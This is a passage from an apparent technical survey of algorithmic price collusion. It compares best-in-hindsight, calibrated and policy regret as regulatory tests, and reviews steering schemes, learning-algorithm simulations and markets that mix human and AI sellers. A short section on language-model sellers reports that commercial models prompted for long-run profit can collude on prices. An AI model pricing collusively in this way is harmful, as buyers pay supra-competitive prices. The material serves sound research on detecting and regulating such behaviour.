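If both charge 3, for instance, $g_1$ is −0.145 and $g_2$ is 0.075, so the right-hand side is 3.005, slightly more than the 3 the buyer pays. When both sellers have no best-in-hindsight regret, $g_1$ and $g_2$ average zero or less over the game. Buyers therefore pay at most 2.085 a round on average, about 4 percent more than in equilibrium. If a cartel always charged 3, buyers would pay 50 percent more than in equilibrium, and seller 2 would fail the weaker test with a regret of 0.075.

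A regulator's tolerance could matter as much as its choice of standard. Suppose the regulator uses calibrated regret but lets sellers pass with up to 0.006 a round. The sellers could then both charge a price of 3 in 8 percent of rounds and 2 in the rest. Seller 2's calibrated regret would be exactly 0.006 and seller 1's would be zero. Buyers would pay 2.08 on average, about the most they could pay under the weaker standard with no tolerance.

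These figures apply only to this table of profits. Hartline and colleagues wanted to prove that steering is possible and did not look for the market where it does the most damage.

### Why seller 1 does not use a steady mix

Seller 1 could earn more by randomizing its price throughout the game. If it charges 1 with probability 0.47 and 3 otherwise, seller 2 earns slightly more by charging 3 than by charging 2, and much more than by charging 1, so it learns to always charge 3. Seller 1 then earns 0.872 when it charges 1 and 1.845 when it charges 3. Its average is about 1.39, which is its Stackelberg value.

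| | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit | Buyers pay | Seller 1's best-in-hindsight regret | Seller 2's best-in-hindsight regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 2 | 1.23 | 0.77 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Two phases | 1.26 | 0.79 | 2.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Steady mix | 1.39 | 0.79 | 2.18 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Both charge 3 | 1.85 | 1.16 | 3.00 | 0 | 0.075 |

The steady mix is better for seller 1 and worse for buyers, who pay 9 percent more than in equilibrium. But seller 1 would fail even the weaker test by a wide margin. Seller 2 always charges 3, so seller 1 could have earned 1.845 a round by always charging 3 too. Its best-in-hindsight regret is therefore about 0.46 a round.

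With two phases, seller 1 charges 1 about as often, but does so while seller 2 also charges 1. A price of 3 would have earned seller 1 no more in those rounds, so seller 1 has no regret for not charging 3. Seller 1 passes because of the order of the prices.

So the weaker standard does constrain seller 1. In this example, seller 1 earns about 1.26 a round instead of the 1.39 it could have earned, and the extra cost to buyers falls from 9 percent to 2.4 percent. Seller 1 earns less than its Stackelberg value, unlike the leader in the two-phase game by Deng and colleagues, which earned far more than its own. The example is interesting only because both sellers pass.

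### How exact the market has to be

The theorem shows that such a market exists, but not how common such markets are. The example suggests that a small change in demand can be enough to make the plan fail.

In this market, 11.2 percent of buyers value product 1 at 0 and product 2 at 3. If some of them, amounting to 2 percent of all buyers, valued product 1 at 1 instead, seller 2's profit from charging 3 against a price of 1 would fall from 0.385 to 0.355. Price 3 would then build a smaller lead over price 2 in the cheap phase, and seller 2 would switch to 2 after only $0.73T$ dear rounds. The sellers need more than $T$ dear rounds just to recover their losses from the cheap phase, so the plan would lose money.

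If the same number of buyers moved the other way, seller 2 would earn 0.415 by charging 3 while seller 1 charged 1, so it would charge 3 from the start. Seller 1 would then have a regret of about 0.98 for each low-price round and would fail the weaker test.

The adjustment $\varepsilon$ also has to be in the right range. If it is above about 0.005, seller 2 takes so long to move from 1 to 3 that no length of the dear phase lets both sellers pass exactly. If it is very small, seller 2 is slow to learn in the cheap phase that 1 is better than 3, and seller 1 builds up regret every time seller 2 charges 3.

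Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.004 and seller 2 sees what every price would have earned. Seller 2 uses multiplicative weights with a learning rate of 0.005, as Nisan and Zerah did in their simulations of a different market. In a game of a million rounds, seller 2 would charge 3 in roughly 35,000 of the 476,000 cheap rounds, which alone would give seller 1 a best-in-hindsight regret of about 0.03 a round. With ten million rounds, this regret falls to about 0.003. The theorem avoids the problem by letting $\varepsilon$ shrink as the game gets longer, so the buyers' values differ slightly with the length of the game.

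The plan's return is also modest given how much precision it needs. Seller 1 gives up 0.615 a round, half its equilibrium profit, for $T$ rounds and then earns an extra 0.615 a round for $1.1T$ rounds. That is a return of 10 percent over roughly the length of one phase. If each phase took a year, a seller that could earn more than about 10 percent a year elsewhere would do better to charge the equilibrium price.

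Other markets may leave more room for error. The example has only three useful prices and one change of plan, and sellers with finer price lists would have more ways to steer each other. But the theorem is not evidence that such steering is likely in an ordinary market.

### What seller 1 has to know

Seller 1 needs to know how long the game will last, because the plan works only once. When price 2 catches up, seller 2 switches to it, and seller 1's profit from charging 3 drops to 1.155, below its equilibrium profit. Going back to a price of 1 would not restart the plan, because price 1 is by then about $0.4T$ behind price 3 in seller 2's totals and would gain only $\varepsilon$ a round. Seller 2 would keep charging 3, and each new round in which seller 1 charged 1 would add 0.97 to seller 1's total regret, as in the steady mix.

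If the market outlasts the plan, seller 1 can return to the equilibrium price and keep what it has gained. But this one-time gain of $0.0615T$ becomes negligible when averaged over a long enough period. In a market that lasted ten times as long, it would raise seller 1's profit by about 0.2 percent.

An exception arises if seller 2 restarts its algorithm from time to time. Nisan and Zerah describe a standard way to adapt a learner designed for a known horizon to an unknown one, by running it for 2 rounds, then restarting it for 4, then 8, and so on. Each restart erases the old totals. If seller 1 knew the schedule, it could repeat the two phases within each run, and both sellers would pass at the end of each run.

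Seller 1 also needs to know demand, including how much seller 2 would earn at prices it isn't charging. Otherwise, seller 1 can't tell whether a low-price phase will make price 3 look better than price 2, or how long the high-price phase can last. It may not be able to learn this by trial and error. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) proves that a leader can't learn through repeated play how to steer a general no-regret learner to the Stackelberg outcome. It also gives methods that work under further assumptions about the learner's algorithm. The two-phase plan has a different aim, but it works only for a narrow range of phase lengths, which leaves seller 1 little room to experiment.

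Finally, seller 1 needs to know what kind of algorithm its rival uses. The theorem covers mean-based learners, and a seller can have vanishing best-in-hindsight regret without being one. For example, Hartline and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that online gradient ascent is not mean-based. The theorem doesn't apply to such a seller, though steering may still work on it. If seller 2 gave more weight to recent rounds, it would notice sooner that 2 was the better reply to 3, and seller 1 would have to end the high-price phase before recovering its losses.

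### A low-regret record from an algorithm with no guarantee

The definition of manipulation requires both sellers' algorithms to meet the standard. In the example, seller 1's algorithm is a fixed schedule of prices that ignores sales. Its record has vanishing best-in-hindsight regret because of how seller 2 responds. If seller 2 had charged 2 throughout, the same schedule would have given seller 1 a regret of about 0.22 a round.

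No algorithm that guarantees vanishing best-in-hindsight regret against every rival could carry out this plan. By the end of the cheap phase, seller 1 has earned $0.155T$ less than it would have by always charging 2. If seller 2 then kept charging 1, a price of 2 would also be the best reply in every remaining round, so seller 1 could never make up the loss. Its regret at the end of the game would be at least 0.074 a round. An algorithm with the guarantee has to rule out this outcome, so it would have to leave the cheap phase early.

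Whether seller 1 counts as compliant therefore depends on whether the regulator judges the record of a run or the software that produced it. Hartline and colleagues judge the record, and they prove that nobody can reliably estimate from a single run an algorithm's regret averaged over all the random choices it might have made. Under their approach, seller 1 passes the weaker test. A regulator that instead required each seller to use software with a proven no-regret guarantee would exclude seller 1's schedule without adopting calibrated regret, but it would have to inspect the software.

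## Two learning sellers facing each other

If both sellers use algorithms that guarantee vanishing best-in-hindsight regret, high prices are still possible, although the standard algorithms tend to reach competitive ones. Sellers whose algorithms lack the guarantee, such as Q-learners, can reach high prices in several ways.

### High prices with no best-in-hindsight regret

Suppose two sellers have no costs, and one buyer arrives each round who will pay up to 1. The cheaper seller gets the sale, and if their prices are equal, each gets it half the time. The monopoly price is 1 and the competitive price is close to 0. Now suppose both sellers always charge the same random price $X$, with

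$$\Pr(X > x) = \frac{1}{e\,x} \quad \text{for } \tfrac{1}{e} \le x < 1 .$$

The price is never below $1/e$, or about 0.37, and it is exactly 1 with probability $1/e$. Its average is

$$\frac{1}{e} + \int_{1/e}^{1} \frac{dx}{e\,x} = \frac{2}{e} \approx 0.74 .$$

Buyers therefore pay 74 percent of the monopoly price on average, and each seller earns $1/e$ a round. A seller that always charged one fixed price instead would earn the following:

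| Fixed price | Chance that the other seller charges more | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 100% | 0.300 |
| 0.40 | 92% | 0.368 |
| 0.60 | 61% | 0.368 |
| 0.80 | 46% | 0.368 |
| 1.00 | 0% (but a tie 37% of the time) | 0.184 |

No fixed price earns more than the 0.368 each seller makes, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium and both sellers pass the weaker test. They fail the stronger one by a wide margin. If a seller cut every price it charged by a tiny amount, it would win every sale instead of half of them and double its profit, so its calibrated regret is also about 0.37 a round.

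According to Ligett and Piliouras in *Beating the Best Nash without Regret*, Nadav and Piliouras showed in 2010 that regret-minimising sellers can make significant profits in this kind of market, even when there are only two. Maiti and colleagues say the 2010 example used linear demand. The construction above also works for linear demand if $x$ stands for a share of the monopoly profit instead of a price. For instance, if demand is $1 - p$, the sellers' prices range from about 0.10 to the monopoly price of 0.50, and each seller earns $1/e$ of the monopoly profit.

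Maiti and colleagues computed the best such equilibrium for four kinds of demand and found that each seller's share tends to about $1/e$ in all four as the price grid gets finer. They prove a much weaker result for every demand function that never rises with price, a share of at least $1/(4e^2)$, or 3.4 percent.

### How high the price can go

In the market with a fixed number of buyers, $2/e$ is the highest average price that two sellers can sustain without best-in-hindsight regret. Maiti and colleagues show that any coarse correlated equilibrium can be turned into one where all sellers charge the same price, without changing their total profit, so it is enough to consider those. Let each of $n$ sellers earn $U$ a round. Since no fixed price $x$ would earn more, $\Pr(X > x)$ is at most $U/x$, and the average price is at most

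$$\int_0^1 \min\left(1, \frac{U}{x}\right) dx = U\left(1 + \ln\frac{1}{U}\right).$$

The average price is also the sellers' total profit, $nU$. So $\ln(1/U)$ must be at least $n-1$, which makes $U$ at most $e^{-(n-1)}$ and the average price at most $n/e^{\,n-1}$:

| Sellers | Highest average price, as a share of the monopoly price |
|---|---|
| 2 | 74% |
| 3 | 41% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 5 | 9% |
| 6 | 4% |

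The weaker standard therefore gives buyers little protection in a market with two or three sellers and a lot in a market with six.

With two sellers, the stronger standard, vanishing calibrated regret, keeps profits low if both meet it. Maiti and colleagues prove that each seller then earns at most one price step per buyer, or 0.01 if there are 100 possible prices. They also construct a case in which only one seller meets the standard, the other has vanishing best-in-hindsight regret, and both earn a fixed share of the monopoly profit however fine the price grid is. With three or more sellers, two that meet the stronger standard are enough to bring everyone's profit down.

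When costs differ, the stronger standard does not determine the exact price. Maiti and colleagues ran pairs of learners with vanishing calibrated regret for ten million rounds, with 100 possible prices up to 1. One seller had no costs. When the other's cost was 0.5, the price settled close to 0.5, as competition would suggest. When the other's cost was 1, the most common price was about 0.8, and changing the learning rates moved it to about 0.7 or 0.9. These lower prices favour buyers, since the seller with no costs could have charged almost 1.

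### A market where the weaker standard is enough

The high-price equilibrium depends on how buyers respond to a price difference. Martin Bichler and colleagues, in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, study a market where products differ and each seller's sales are

$$0.48 - 0.9\,p_i + 0.6\,p_j .$$

With no costs, the competitive price is 0.40 and the monopoly price is 0.80. A search for the coarse correlated equilibrium furthest from the competitive outcome found only prices close to 0.40.

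A short calculation shows why. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the amounts by which the two sellers' prices differ from 0.40 in some round. By charging 0.40 instead, seller 1 would have gained $0.9\,d_1^2 - 0.6\,d_1 d_2$, and the same holds for seller 2 with the subscripts exchanged. The two gains add up to

$$0.9\,(d_1^2 + d_2^2) - 1.2\,d_1 d_2 \;\ge\; 0.3\,(d_1^2 + d_2^2).$$

If neither seller has best-in-hindsight regret, the left side averages zero or less, so both prices must be 0.40 in almost every round. The argument holds whenever a seller's own price affects its sales more than its rival's price does, as long as no price drives sales to zero. In such a market, the weaker standard rules out persistently high prices, so a regulator would gain nothing in the long run by requiring the stronger one.

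The tolerance still matters. If both sellers always charged 0.52, almost a third of the way to the monopoly price, each could gain only about 0.006 a round by switching to its best reply of 0.44, so a test that tolerated that much regret would pass them both.

### Learners built to keep prices high

Maiti and colleagues show how to build two learners that reach any chosen coarse correlated equilibrium. Both sellers store the same list of price pairs, in the proportions the equilibrium requires. For a million rounds, the list has about a thousand entries. Each seller cycles through the list, charging its own price from each pair. If one seller ever departs from the list, the other switches permanently to a standard no-regret algorithm.

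Each of these learners has vanishing best-in-hindsight regret against any rival. While both keep to the list, no fixed price would do better, and if either departs from it, the standard algorithm takes over. A regulator that required a proven no-regret guarantee would exclude the fixed schedule in the previous section but would have to approve these two programs.

Two firms could hardly arrive at the same thousand-entry list independently. Someone must have given it to both, which is evidence of the kind of agreement courts already look for. This example shows that a no-regret guarantee does not rule out a cartel, but it doesn't show that ordinary learners form one.

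### Why standard learners compete

Nisan and Zerah started with simulations of the logit market from the Q-learning experiments of Calvano and colleagues, where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. Sellers could choose from 15 prices. Over a million rounds, both multiplicative weights and Follow the Perturbed Leader settled at the competitive price.

Nisan and Zerah then proved that vanishing best-in-hindsight regret cannot be the whole explanation. Their proof uses a logit market in which costs are zero, buyers must buy from one of the two sellers, and the competitive price is 2. The sellers switch prices together, for example both charging 3 in ten of every eleven rounds and 30 in the other. Each earns 1.5 when the price is 3 and 15 when it is 30, for an average of 2.73, compared with 1 at the competitive price. The best fixed price is about 26.75, which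 would win nearly every buyer when the other seller charges 30 but would earn only 2.34 on average. Best-in-hindsight regret is therefore negative, while calibrated regret is about 1.03.

The same construction works for any price above 2, partly because the monopoly price in this market is infinite. The theorem does not establish how high prices could go if buyers could choose to buy nothing.

A property that Nisan and Zerah call domination-avoiding rules out such outcomes. A price is $\delta$-dominated at a given point in the game if some other price would have earned more in at least a share $1-\delta$ of the rounds so far. A learner is domination-avoiding if, for every $\varepsilon$, there is a $\delta$ such that in the long run it charges $\delta$-dominated prices in at most a share $\varepsilon$ of rounds, whatever its rivals do. In the example, 26.75 earns more than 30 in every round,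 whether the other seller charges 3 or 30, so a domination-avoiding seller would stop charging 30.

This is a milder requirement than being mean-based, because a domination-avoiding learner need only avoid prices that have done worse than another almost every time. Nisan and Zerah prove that the class includes:

- fictitious play and all mean-based learners (those designed for a fixed horizon need the doubling restarts from the previous section)
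- multiplicative weights with a learning rate that falls over time, which is not mean-based
- every learner with vanishing calibrated regret, since a seller that kept charging a dominated price would regret not having replaced it
- learners that run a separate copy of any of these for each of finitely many situations, such as each pair of prices from the previous round

### The elimination argument

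Suppose both sellers in the simulated logit market choose prices from 1.00 to 1.95 in steps of 0.05. If the other seller charges 1.95, charging 1.95 earns 0.337 and charging 1.90 earns 0.362. If the other seller charges 1.45, they earn 0.103 and 0.117 respectively. Charging 1.90 earns more than charging 1.95 whatever the other seller charges, so two domination-avoiding sellers almost stop charging 1.95.

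Once neither seller charges 1.95, 1.85 does better than 1.90 by the same comparison in almost every round, and both sellers drop 1.90 as well. They drop low prices in the same way, starting from the lowest. Only 1.45 and 1.50 remain, on either side of the competitive price. Nisan and Zerah prove that in any symmetric logit market with two sellers, only prices within two grid steps of the competitive price can remain.

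Both sellers must be domination-avoiding, because each step relies on the rival having already dropped the higher prices. The result is therefore consistent with the steering in the previous section, where seller 1 charged 1 for the whole first phase even though it always earned more from a price of 2. If it had been domination-avoiding, it would have dropped 1, and both sellers would have ended up at the competitive price of 2.

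The argument does not extend to a market where the cheaper seller takes every buyer. If the other seller charges 0.50, prices of 0.99 and 1 both earn nothing, so 0.99 is not better than 1 in every round. In the equilibrium at the start of this section, no price the sellers use does worse than another in almost every round. Two sellers that cycle through those prices, and switch to multiplicative weights if the other departs from the cycle, are therefore domination-avoiding, even though buyers pay 74 percent of the monopoly price.

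### Mean-based sellers

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) prove in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that in that market too, if two sellers both use mean-based learners with vanishing best-in-hindsight regret, the record of their prices converges to the competitive price.

A mix of prices can dominate a price that no single price dominates. A seller that usually charges 0.99 and occasionally charges the lowest possible price earns more on average than one that always charges 1, whatever the rival does. At least one price in the mix must therefore have a higher average profit than a price of 1 does. A mean-based learner compares average profits, so it drops 1, and the elimination continues.

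Bichler and colleagues prove a general version. If all players in a finite game use mean-based learners, in almost every round they play actions that survive repeated elimination of dominated actions, including those dominated only by a mix of others. When the cheapest of several identical sellers takes the whole market, only the competitive price survives, and with linear demand at most two neighbouring prices do. The result holds even if sellers see only noisy profits at the prices they charge and enter the market at different times. The theorem gives no convergence time. In their simulations, multiplicative weights converged in only a few rounds, while EXP3 took noticeably longer.

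Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also show that the result has limits. Prices can rise close to the monopoly level when a rival chooses its pricing to maximise profit against a no-regret seller instead of using a mean-based learner.

### Simulations of bandit algorithms

Many practical pricing algorithms are not mean-based. Bichler and colleagues tested four bandit algorithms, which learn only from the profits they actually make:

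- epsilon-greedy, which usually charges the best price so far and sometimes a random one
- Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible profit for each price at random and charges the price with the highest draw
- a version of EXP3 with a fixed amount of exploration
- upper confidence bound (UCB), which charges the price with the highest profit that the data so far make plausible

The simulations paired sellers in five markets with 21 possible prices. Each simulation lasted 250,000 rounds and was run ten times. Prices clearly above the competitive level appeared only when both sellers used UCB, but the outcome varied a lot between runs. When the two sellers used different algorithms, prices stayed at or close to the competitive level. The effect was also much smaller with more than three sellers.

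UCB randomises only to break ties, so two identical copies tend to try the same prices at the same time. In the linear market above, a seller whose rival always charges the same price earns $p(0.48 - 0.3p)$, which is highest at the monopoly price of 0.80. It never learns what it would earn by undercutting. If both sellers settle at 0.80, each earns 0.192 a round, but either could earn 0.256 by cutting its own price to 0.53. The best-in-hindsight regret of 0.064 is a third of the seller's profit, so the sellers would fail even the weaker test.

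Whenever two sellers settle at a single pair of prices, the best replacement rule and the best fixed price are the same, so the two tests give the same result. A seller can pass one test and fail the other only if its prices keep varying.

Bichler and colleagues conclude that people often overstate the risk of algorithmic collusion. Their evidence supports this for sellers who choose their algorithms independently. But they note that more than 130 companies were selling pricing software by 2021, and two rivals that buy the same product may run the identical copies that caused trouble in the simulations.

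### Q-learning

The Q-learners that Calvano and colleagues simulated in 2020 remember both sellers' prices from the previous round. For each such state $s$ and each price $p$, they estimate

$$Q(s, p) = \text{profit now} + \beta \times \text{value of the state that follows},$$

where $\beta$ is the weight on the future. Memory alone would not lead to collusion, because running a separate domination-avoiding learner for each state is still domination-avoiding. According to Nisan and Zerah, the difference comes from the second term. A Q-learner can learn that a price cut leads to a state with low profits, and it then avoids the cut even though it would pay at once.

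In their logit market, two sellers that both charged about 1.70 would capture about 70 percent of the possible gain from collusion. Each would earn 0.304 a round, compared with 0.223 at competitive prices. A seller that cut its price to 1.57 would earn an extra 0.017 that round. If just one round of competitive prices followed, the seller would lose 0.081, so the cut would not be worthwhile if it weights the next round at more than about a fifth of the current one. A test of either regret measure leaves out that later loss and counts the missed 0.017 as regret.

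Later studies, several of which Bichler and colleagues summarise, questioned how easily this happens outside the original simulations. Abada and colleagues found no collusion when Q-learners explore enough. Asker and colleagues found that the outcome depends on details such as whether the learner also updates its estimates for prices it did not charge. Eschenbaum and colleagues found that collusion breaks down when sellers train their algorithms in one environment and use them in another. Q-learning also needs a lot of training and adapts slowly, and there is little evidence that many firms use it to set prices. The original simulations still clearly show that learners can reward and punish each other without being programmed to, but they are weaker evidence of how common collusion is in real markets.

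### Sellers that leave rivals out of their demand model

Many firms use a simpler method. They fit a demand curve to their own past prices and sales, then charge the price that maximises profit on that curve. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, study what happens when all sellers do this and leave their rivals' prices out of the model. The sellers first try random prices independently of each other, then refit their curves every round.

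The linear market above shows how this can raise prices. If both sellers raise their prices by 0.1, each sells 0.03 less, because its own increase reduces its sales by 0.09 and its rival's increase adds 0.06. A seller whose model omits its rival concludes that buyers are only a third as sensitive to its price as they really are. If the two prices have always moved together, the fitted curve is $0.48 - 0.3p$, and the best price on it is 0.80, the monopoly price.

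The sellers' prices can become correlated even if they start out uncorrelated. Baek and colleagues prove that if the sellers' average trial prices are similar and on the same side of the competitive price, the sellers adjust in the same direction. This creates a lasting correlation that keeps their prices above the competitive level. With two sellers, these conditions cover at least a quarter of the possible starting points. When all sellers start from the same average price, the final price can reach the monopoly level, even if they start below the competitive price. The effect also appeared in simulations based on the Boston rental market, with different products and nonlinear demand.

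In *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, Wu and Zeevi (2026) study similar sellers that keep experimenting while they learn. If the experiments become less frequent or smaller over time, the outcome depends on chance. In a market with a competitive price of 1.56 and a collusive price of 2.08, three 10,000-round runs of the same simulation ended near the competitive price, near the collusive price and between the two. If the sellers keep experimenting at a constant rate, prices converge to the competitive level, but the experiments permanently reduce their profits.

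Wu and Zeevi then let each seller choose whether to include its rivals' prices in its model. Sellers that include them earn more than those that don't, and if all sellers include them, prices become competitive. They conclude that leaving rivals out is not a reliable way to collude. This conclusion is convincing as long as sellers that leave rivals out keep experimenting heavily, because their profits then fall below the competitive level. Sellers that stop experimenting, as in the model by Baek and colleagues, can earn more than competitive profits, so they may see no reason to start including rivals' prices.

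Neither regret test depends on why the price is high. In the linear market, two sellers that settle at a price $d$ above the competitive one each have a regret of $0.4\,d^2$ per round under both standards. These sellers have made a statistical mistake and are not punishing anyone. But buyers pay more because of the mistake, and each seller could correct it on its own.

### Language-model sellers

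Large language models are a harder case because nobody has derived a regret guarantee from the way they choose prices. Nisan and Zerah recount that Sara Fish and colleagues found commercial models can also collude in the logit market used in the Q-learning experiments. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* cites Fish's experiments as evidence that prompts can steer models towards collusion. A prompt that asks for high long-run profit gives a model the same reason a Q-learner has to avoid a price cut that would start a price war.

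A language model's prices depend on its training, its prompt and the history it sees, and its provider can update it at any time. A proof about multiplicative weights does not apply to a seller that uses a language model. A regulator would have to measure the regret in that seller's actual sales, and measure it again when the model or the prompt changed.

### Policy regret

Policy regret is a measure for far-sighted sellers. Unlike the other two, it takes into account how a rival would have reacted to different prices. If $q^t(p)$ is the price the rival would have charged in round $t$ had the seller charged $p$ from the start, and $q^t$ is the price it actually charged, the seller's policy regret is

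$$\max_p \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\,u(p, q^t(p)) - u(p^t, q^t)\,\right].$$

Suppose both sellers in the linear market start at 0.80 and then always match the other's previous price. They stay at 0.80 and earn 0.192 a round. If either seller had always charged some other price, its rival would have matched it, and no common price earns more than 0.192. So both sellers have vanishing policy regret at the monopoly price, although each has a best-in-hindsight regret of 0.064.

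If one of them instead charged the competitive price of 0.40 throughout, the other would match it, and both would earn 0.144. The first seller would have almost no best-in-hindsight regret but a policy regret of 0.048. So a seller can't keep both kinds of regret low against a rival that matches prices.

The guarantees for domination-avoiding sellers don't cover policy-regret learners, because those guarantees require a seller to give up any price that almost always earns less in the current round. A policy-regret learner keeps such a price if cutting it would make the rival respond with lower prices. A legal standard based on policy regret would let sellers justify high prices by the threat of a price war, which Hartline and colleagues count as collusion. The standard would also be hard to audit, since sales records don't show how a rival would have reacted to prices the seller never charged.

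### Markets with human and AI sellers

Even if far-sighted agents can sustain high prices among themselves, some of their competitors may be people who set prices by simpler methods. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* models this with $N$ sellers in a market where the seller with the lowest price gets every buyer. The AI agents start from an equilibrium of the repeated game, possibly at monopoly prices. One seller then replaces its agent with a person who sets prices with vanishing best-in-hindsight regret.

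If that seller was earning no more than the median profit, the average price falls to at most $(1 + \ln N)/N$ of the monopoly price, or 33 percent with ten sellers. A seller that earned $1/N$ in the original equilibrium cannot earn more after the switch, or it would already have had a reason to leave the equilibrium. If its rivals often charged high prices, a seller with no regret would earn more than $1/N$, so their prices must be low most of the time. Substituting $U = 1/N$ into the earlier formula for $n$ learning sellers gives the bound.

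If several people set prices this way, the bounds in the table of sellers above apply whatever the AI agents do. Two such sellers keep the average price at or below 74 percent of the monopoly price, and five keep it below 10 percent, even in a market with many AI agents. This favours the weaker standard, because a regulator could push prices down by enforcing it on a few sellers.

With only two sellers, though, the price can stay high after the switch. It can also stay high with any number of sellers if the AI agents know which competitors are human and adapt to them. The model's human sellers are also idealised, since real people may take a long time to reach low regret or may follow a price leader.

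Laboratory experiments with human participants have produced mixed results. Normann and Sternberg, and later Werner, found that prices rise as more sellers use algorithms. Schauer and Schnurr found that prices can be lower in markets with both people and algorithms than in all-human markets, because people and algorithms have trouble coordinating.

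## One compliant seller and one rival that ignores the test

Two sellers that both keep their calibrated regret low end up at competitive prices, at least when the cheaper seller wins every buyer. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that if only one seller keeps its calibrated regret low, the other can bring prices close to the monopoly level on its own, without threats, and both sellers profit from it.

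### The model and the main theorems

This section uses the winner-takes-all market from the start of the previous section, where sellers have no costs and the buyer will pay up to 1. Prices are multiples of $1/k$, and no Nash equilibrium of the one-round game includes a price above $2/k$, which is 0.02 with 100 possible prices. One seller, the learner, enters first and deploys any algorithm with vanishing best-in-hindsight regret. Its rival then chooses an algorithm to maximise its own profit while the learner's algorithm keeps running.

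The rival only needs to draw a new price each round from a fixed distribution, whatever the learner does. Each price the learner might charge then has a constant expected profit, so a learner with vanishing regret must charge the most profitable one in nearly every round. The rival can therefore in effect set the learner's price through its choice of distribution.

The rival can keep prices above the competitive level even by choosing its own price uniformly at random between 0 and 1. A learner that charges $x$ then earns $x(1-x)$ on average, so it settles at 0.5 and earns 0.25 a round. The rival earns 0.125 a round on average, all from rounds in which its price is below 0.5, and buyers pay 0.375 on average. The paper's proof guarantees the rival only 6/625, or about 0.01. This bound is enough for the theorem because it stays the same as the price grid gets finer, while the competitive price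 falls to zero.

The learner always shares in the gains. Suppose the rival earns $c$ a round on average, however it sets its prices. Then it must charge at least $c/2$ in at least a fraction $c/2$ of the rounds. A seller that always charged $c/2$ would win or tie all of those rounds and earn at least $c^2/8$ a round on average. A learner without regret does at least as well as any fixed price, so it also earns at least $c^2/8$.

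Together, these results imply that if the rival does at least as well as it would with random prices, both profits and the average price stay at a fixed fraction of the monopoly level. This holds for every no-regret learner, including one with vanishing calibrated regret.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues present the condition on the rival as mild, but many ordinary algorithms don't meet it. With 100 prices, a rival that also ran a learner with vanishing calibrated regret would earn at most 0.01 a round, far less than 0.125. To do better, the rival has to compare whole pricing policies over periods long enough for the compliant seller's learner to adapt. A rival that judged each price by the profit it made that round would undercut the compliant seller.

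### The best fixed distribution

The rival can do almost three times as well as with uniform prices by drawing its price from the distribution at the start of the previous section, where the chance of a price above $x$ is $1/(ex)$ for $x$ between $1/e$ and 1. Both sellers always charged the same random price in that section, but here only the rival draws from the distribution, and the learner sets its price without knowing the draw.

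The learner earns $x \cdot 1/(ex) = 1/e$, or about 0.37, at any price from $1/e$ to just under 1. It therefore has no reason to prefer the higher prices, and if it settled just below $1/e$, it would win every buyer and leave the rival nothing. To prevent this, the rival charges 1 slightly more often, say in 38 percent of rounds instead of 36.8 percent, and charges its other prices slightly less often. The learner now earns 0.380 at a price just under 1 and 0.370 at a price of 0.50, so it learns to charge just under 1.

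Ignoring this small adjustment, the rival charges 1 in 37 percent of rounds, and the learner wins those at a price of almost 1. In the other rounds, the rival undercuts the learner and earns

$$\int_{1/e}^{1} x \cdot \frac{1}{e x^2}\, dx = \frac{1}{e} \approx 0.37$$

per round, averaged over the whole game. Each seller therefore earns about 0.37, and buyers pay about 0.74.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found the best distribution numerically for grids of up to 200 prices. Each seller earned about $(k-1)/(ek)$ a round, which is 0.364 with 100 prices, and buyers paid about 0.73. The learner was indifferent among all prices from 0.36 to 0.98, and a little extra probability on 0.99 made 0.98 its best reply. These figures agree with the calculation above. The paper leaves the exact formula for a finite grid as an open problem.

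With continuous prices, it is easy to see why the rival can't do better. Let $U$ be the learner's profit per round. Since no price $x$ earns the learner more than $U$, the chance that the rival charges more than $x$ is at most $U/x$. The rival does best if it makes this an equality at every price from $U$ up to 1 and the learner charges just under 1. The rival then earns $U \ln(1/U)$, which is largest when $U = 1/e$. Other choices of $U$ give the following:

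| Rival's lowest price ($U$) | Learner earns | Rival earns | Buyers pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.97 |

The rival loses only 6 percent of its profit if its price distribution starts at 0.25 or 0.50 instead of 0.37, so it doesn't need to get the probabilities exactly right. The choice affects buyers much more. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* uses the version that starts at 0.50 as a punishment. Two agents charge 1 until one of them deviates, and the other then switches to this distribution. A seller can therefore use the same random prices with or without a threat.

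### Why neither seller would change its algorithm

If the learner has vanishing calibrated regret, the two algorithms are in equilibrium, meaning that neither seller could earn noticeably more by switching to a different algorithm. In the long run, the rival can't earn more than its Stackelberg value against such a learner, and its fixed price distribution already earns that much. The rival doesn't react to the learner's prices, so no algorithm could do better for the learner than charging the most profitable price every round, which it almost does.

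The Stackelberg cap therefore doesn't help buyers. It limits the rival's profit to 0.37 a round, but a competitive seller in this market would earn at most 0.01. Buyers also pay the learner's profit, which has no such cap.

According to Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*, two of the researchers, Natalie Collina and Eshwar Arunachaleswaran, at first thought the result had little to do with real markets. They expected the learner's owner to switch algorithms after noticing that a competitor was profiting at its expense. They later realised that the two profits were nearly equal and that the owner would gain nothing by switching.

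Two compliant sellers, by contrast, are not in equilibrium. Suppose each can choose between a learner with vanishing calibrated regret and the fixed distribution:

| Algorithms | Each seller earns | Buyers pay |
|---|---|---|
| Two learners | 0.01 or less | 0.02 or less |
| One learner, one fixed distribution | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| Two fixed distributions | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Each seller wants to do the opposite of what the other does. If both comply, either can raise its profit from 0.01 to 0.37 by abandoning its learner, and the other will profit just as much. A regulator therefore can't expect sellers to keep complying without enforcement. Enforcement against only one of them could leave buyers worse off, since they pay more when one seller uses a learner than when neither does.

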